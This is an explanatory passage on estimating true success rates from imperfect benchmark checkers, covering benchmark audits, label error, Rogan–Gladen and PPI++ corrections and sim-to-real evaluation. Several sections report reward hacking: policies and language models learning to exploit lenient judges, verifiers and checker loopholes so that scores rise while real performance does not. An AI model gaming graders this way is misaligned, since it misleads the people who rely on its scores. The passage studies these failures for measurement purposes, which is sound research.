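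Wan and colleagues know of no such measurement for robots, although the simulators and training code are available. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one for language models. When a weak model supplied the reward, the training score rose sharply, while the score from a panel of other models rose much less and soon levelled off. On an independent medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger model as the training judge, the score kept rising, but the panel still rejected some of the work that the judge newly credited.

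### What automated audits of agent benchmarks find

Language models can do much of the reading in these steps. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used one to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the model reads the instruction, the environment and the grading code. It checks for instructions that leave out something the grader requires, environments that lack a tool the task needs, and tests that are too narrow, too broad or wrong. Each finding includes a severity, the files that support it and a suggested fix.

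The audit found a major problem in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. It flagged 60 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified as having a major problem, and none of the 114 in the telecom part of τ²-bench.

Several checks show how far to trust these figures:

| Check | Result under a strict match (%) | Counting partial matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 major findings, reviewed by experts | 73 correct | 91 correct |
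| 30 minor findings, reviewed by experts | 63 correct | 83 correct |
| 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor also read records of agents' attempts | 92 correct | 96 correct |
| 21 problems that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers fixed independently | 67 found | 81 found |

About a quarter of the major findings from reading alone were not fully right, and the auditor missed between a fifth and a third of the problems that maintainers had thought worth fixing. Records of real attempts help a great deal. When Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks with and without them, reading the task files alone caught only about half of the major problems that the auditor found with the records. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) introduced an earlier auditor, BenchGuard, which did slightly worse on one scientific benchmark and found as many problems on another.

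Running a counterexample is a better way to check a suspected grader fault than asking for a second opinion. Zhang and colleagues had a language model audit the graders of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and it reported 723 faults. A second model tried to refute them and left 158. The team then tested 70 of these by running counterexamples. They found that 36 were real and 2 were false, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks. One of the faulty graders gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

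Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks with simulated or physical robots because grading them depends heavily on physics and simulator settings, which their criteria don't cover. A robot benchmark needs an auditor that can build states in the simulator, as SimAudit does.

### What happens to the old scores

Repairing a checker slightly changes what it measures, so scores from before and after the repair aren't comparable. If one policy scored 62% with the old pan checker and a newer policy scores 58% with the repaired one, the newer policy may still be better. Comparing them requires scoring both with the same version of the checker.

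A designer who changes a checker can sometimes re-score saved episodes instead of running the policy again. An episode that the old checker rejected usually ran to the time limit, so the designer can re-score it if the log contains everything the new checker reads. But an accepted episode stopped as soon as the old checker accepted it. If the new checker requires a lid to stay on for a second, for example, the log ends too early and the policy has to run again.

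McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, document what happens when a benchmark changes without clear version numbers. Its developers replaced the reward functions that guide training, and later papers compared methods trained on the old rewards with methods trained on the new ones. McLean and colleagues retrained three methods on both:

| Method | Published success on ten tasks (%) | Retrained, old rewards (%) | Retrained, new rewards (%) |
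|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 17 points in the published figures, but Soft Modularization's result used the old rewards and MOORE's used the new ones. When both use the new rewards, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead. Some of the change comes from imperfect replication, since PaCo's retrained score is 12 points below its published one.

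In this case the rewards changed, not the success check. A new check would directly alter the scores of policies already trained, and if it also supplied the reward, it would alter what new policies learn. The same remedies apply to both kinds of change. *Meta-World+* keeps both sets of rewards as named options, and McLean and colleagues urge researchers to state which version they used and to rerun older methods instead of copying their scores.

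### Cost, and labels that are wrong

The first four steps take little work because they need only short simulations, many of which a language model can write. SimAudit spent less than a dollar per task. Human labeling takes more work. If judging an episode takes a minute, the 8,677 disagreements in *PROVE* would take about 145 hours. Developers can reduce this time by building tasks from shared predicates that have already passed the tests, and by concentrating labels on policies whose scores are close. Leaving validation until after release also takes work, as OSWorld's developers found.

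The more serious objection to human labels is that people make mistakes too. In *PROVE*, a second annotator agreed with the first on 95.4% of 1,000 episodes. If both erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about 2.4% of the time. Labels with that error rate can show that a checker is wrong in 10% of episodes, but they can't establish that one is wrong in only 1%. People agree less when they judge quality. In *R2S-Eval*, three annotators chose the better of two LIBERO videos and were unanimous on 78.5% of pairs.

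When a checker's verdict contradicts a solution's label, both need a second look, because the label may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues made 279 deliberately damaged solutions for two command-line benchmarks, and the official tests accepted 90 of them. On inspection, 75 of those 90 still met every requirement, and only the other 15 exposed a fault in the tests.

A measurement should settle whether the gripper is still holding the lid, because the simulator's contact forces can show this more reliably than a person watching a video. People have to decide whether an off-centre lid counts as "on the pan", because that depends on what the instruction means. If they can't agree, the instruction needs rewriting before any checker can be right.

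## How can a true success rate be estimated from an imperfect detector?

Even a detector that passes most of these tests makes some mistakes. If labelled episodes show how often it accepts failures and how often it rejects successes, a designer can use those rates to estimate the true success rate from the share of episodes the detector accepts.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

Let p be a policy's true success rate and q the share of its episodes that the detector accepts. Write Se for the detector's sensitivity and Sp for its specificity, its rates of correct verdicts on true successes and true failures. The accepted episodes are the true successes it recognises plus the failures it wrongly passes:

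q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test. It is now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.93 accepts 46% of a policy's episodes. The estimated true success rate is (0.46 − 0.07)/0.91, or about 0.43. In 1,000 episodes, there would be about 429 true successes and 571 failures, and the checker would accept about 420 of the successes and 40 of the failures.

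The same checker would underestimate a very good policy's success rate. At a true rate of 90%, it wrongly rejects more episodes than it wrongly accepts, so the score is 88.9%. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 78%. The score is too high for policies below that rate and too low for policies above it.

The formula fails if Se + Sp = 1, because the detector then accepts successes and failures at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. The formula can also return impossible values. If the checker above accepted only 3% of episodes, the estimated success rate would be −4%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that such a result can mean the error rates came from a different population. It can also happen by chance when there are few episodes.

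### Why low scores suffer most

A detector that wrongly accepts few failures can still greatly overstate the success rate when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the detector accepts every success and 5% of failures, and the policy succeeds in 5% of episodes. In 2,000 episodes there are 100 successes and 1,900 failures, and the detector accepts 95 of the failures. The measured success rate is 9.75%, nearly double the true rate, and almost half of the recorded successes are false.

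The share of accepted episodes that are real successes is the positive predictive value, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives as

Se·p / (Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)).

With the same detector and a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, only about 1% of the recorded successes are false. A detector therefore needs much higher specificity on hard new tasks, where every policy scores a few percent, than on easy ones. It also needs higher specificity when it is used to collect rare successes as training data.

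Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how uncertain a corrected low rate can be. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant survey participants (5.3%). The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV, so testing more survey participants would hardly have reduced the uncertainty.

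### Errors that differ between policies

If a detector has the same error rates for two policies, the gap it measures is a fixed fraction of the true one:

q₁ − q₂ = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₁ − p₂).

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The best judge in *FailBench* has an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, which gives a J of 0.54. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so detecting a gap that has shrunk to 0.54 of its size takes about 3.4 times as many episodes (1/0.54²).

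Distinguishing true success rates of 60% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 385 episodes per policy with a perfect detector. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.77, the observed rates are 55.4% and 50%, and the comparison takes about 1,340 episodes per policy. Many published comparisons are too small even for a perfect detector, since Jiang and colleagues found that few reported gains on LIBERO are provably significant.

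Running more episodes doesn't help when the error rates differ between policies. Suppose the detector accepts every true success, and the policies fail in different ways:

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Specificity on this policy's failures | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Observed success rate | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Corrected with its own specificity | 0.60 | 0.55 |
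| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.875 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The worse policy scores higher, and correcting both scores with the average specificity leaves it ahead. A shared correction divides the observed gap by J, which widens the gap but cannot reverse it if the detector is useful. Running more episodes would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with real data. Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions from two other language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's.

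| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates made the mistake much larger. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a newer method explained below, gave the right direction but overestimated the lead.

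Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to use the same correction for both models, but a small one doesn't make doing so safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead when the models were practically tied.

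RoboTwin's original checkers seem to have counted a much larger share of failures as successes for the LingBot policies than for π0.5, so using a single specificity to correct every policy's success rate would give a poor estimate for at least one of them.

### How many labels are enough?

A detector that makes no mistakes on a sample can still have a true error rate above zero. If it wrongly accepts a share f of failures, its chance of rejecting all of n independent failures is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once f exceeds about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this "rule of three" for drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect, and recommends it for samples above 30.

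| Labelled failures, all correctly rejected | Upper limit on the false-success rate | True rate behind a score of 10%, if Se = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5.3% to 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.1% to 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.9% to 10% |

The n in this rule counts true failures, not all labelled episodes. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, finding 300 failures by random sampling takes about 6,000 labels. It is quicker to sample randomly from the episodes the checker accepted and those it rejected separately, then weight each sample by the size of its group. Labelling only the rejected episodes would also be quicker, but it would miss every false success.

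The uncertainty of a corrected score depends on the number of scored episodes n, labelled successes m₁ and labelled failures m₀. Its approximate variance is

[ q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

In the first example, suppose the 46% came from 500 episodes and the error rates from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. The corrected score is then 43%, give or take 5.9 points. Ignoring the detector's errors would give 46%, give or take 4.4 points. Even with unlimited episodes, estimating the error rates from only 200 labels would leave a margin of 3.4 points.

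*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a fixed number of labels between successes and failures. For this checker, the rule gives about 2.2 labelled failures for every labelled success, because the checker's specificity is less certain than its sensitivity and most episodes are failures.

Their example of how many labels are needed is optimistic. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, they report that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide when the judge accepts 30% of answers. But this judge would accept 30% even if every answer were wrong, so the estimated success rate is zero, and the interval is narrow because it can't extend below zero. If the judge accepts half of the answers, the variance formula gives an interval about 21 points wide.

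These calculations treat episodes as independent, although a checker often fails repeatedly on one task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether reviewers of scientific papers had made the same point, and used 164 labelled pairs of comments to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. To calculate the uncertainty, it repeatedly drew whole papers at random instead of single pairs, because comments on the same paper are related. The equivalent for a robot benchmark is to draw whole tasks.

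### A few trusted labels and many cheap verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a detector's success rate without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. It takes the share of episodes the detector accepts in a large set and subtracts the difference between the detector's and human labellers' acceptance rates on a random sample. Suppose the detector accepts 46% of 5,000 episodes, and on 100 others it accepts 45 while people accept 42. The difference is three percentage points, so the estimated success rate is 43%.

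A refinement called PPI++ gives the detector's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as a simple two-group calculation. That calculation uses the labels to estimate what share of accepted episodes and what share of rejected episodes are real successes, then weights the two shares by the size of each group, which comes from the detector's verdicts.

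They also prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator whenever the detector is imperfect but better than chance. The table applies their formulas to a true success rate of 50%, with 100 random labels and unlimited verdicts:

| Method | Standard error, Se = Sp = 0.77 (points) | Standard error, Se = 0.98, Sp = 0.93 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 labels alone | 5.0 | 5.0 |
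| Rogan–Gladen | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| PPI | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| PPI++ | 4.2 | 2.1 |

With the weaker detector, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than a simple average of the labels. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for the correction to be more precise. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can't beat the labels alone at any success rate unless both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. PPI++ avoids this loss of precision in large samples because it relies mostly on the labels when the detector is poor.

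Chen and colleagues found a similar difference on other Chatbot Arena data. They had labels for 10% of about 400 to 500 comparisons per pair of models. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. In some cases, uncorrected intervals missed the true rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it still works when the labelled episodes have a different success rate from the new ones, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same. For example, the detector that accepts every success and 5% of failures overstates the success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time by an average of 2.5 points. If PPI uses labels from that policy and subtracts this excess from the 9.75% score of the weak policy above, it gives 7.25%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 5%.

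Old labels can be reused only if the new policy's failures fool the detector as often as the old policy's did, and checking this requires labelling some of the new failures. When comparing robot policies, it is therefore safer to label a fresh random sample of each policy's runs and estimate its success rate with PPI++.

### Simulated trials as the cheap verdicts

The same method can estimate how well a policy works on a real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, which uses real trials as the trusted labels and simulated trials as the imperfect detector's verdicts. It pairs each real trial with a simulated one that has the same object and starting position. The average difference within these pairs is then used to correct the average score from a larger set of simulations. Unlike the bounds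 for episodes with faulty physics, this correction covers every difference between simulation and reality that affects the average score, including errors in the simulator's success check.

They tested two policies on picking up and placing toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials in each experiment. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
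|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

With the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the average interval from 18.7 to 16 points. Adding simulations eventually stops helping because the 60 pairs limit how precisely SureSim can estimate the difference. In the third experiment, simulated results didn't predict which real trials would go badly, so the correction added as much uncertainty as the simulations removed.

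SureSim's intervals have guaranteed coverage even with few trials, but only if the real and simulated cases are independent draws from the same population. The experiments only approximate this, because the real objects were about 120 toys and most of the simulated ones came from a separate online collection that the team filtered for similar items. The guarantee also requires the real trials to be scored correctly.

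Later methods relax some of these requirements. *X4Val* (2026) trains a model to predict real results from other data, so the real and simulated trials don't have to match. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, bet on each real outcome after looking at simulated ones and calculate an interval from the accumulated winnings. The interval is valid whichever simulators they use and whenever they stop testing. It was about 52% narrower than those of existing methods overall, and 32% narrower with 30 real trials or fewer.

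### After training against the detector

All of these corrections assume that the labelled episodes resemble the ones being scored. Training a policy on the detector's outputs breaks that assumption, because failures that the detector counts as successes become more common.

Suppose a detector accepts every success and 5% of failures, so a policy with a true success rate of 40% scores 43%. Training on the detector's verdicts then teaches the policy to exploit a loophole. Its true rate rises to 45%, but the detector now accepts half of its failures, so it scores 72.5%. Correcting this score with the original specificity of 95% gives 71%, an apparent gain of 31 points when the real gain is 5.

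*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) observed a more extreme version in language models trained with deliberately faulty verifiers. In one experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain range of the right one, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% during training. Halving the range to cover only one side of the right answer lowered the initial error rate but led to worse results. An error rate measured before training therefore does not predict the later error rate or the harm.

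A detector's error rates can also change as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the language model producing the answers became stronger. Labels collected on older robot policies may similarly be out of date, even if no policy was trained on the detector's verdicts.

Wan and colleagues argue that SureSim's correction would also have to be recomputed after retraining, though Badithela and colleagues tested the method only on fixed policies. The remedy is to stop training, choose the checkpoint, and then label a fresh random sample of its episodes. In the loophole example, combining 100 new labels with many verdicts through PPI++ would typically give an estimate of 45%, with a margin of about 8 points. This would rule out the 71% from the old correction, but the estimate applies only to that checkpoint.
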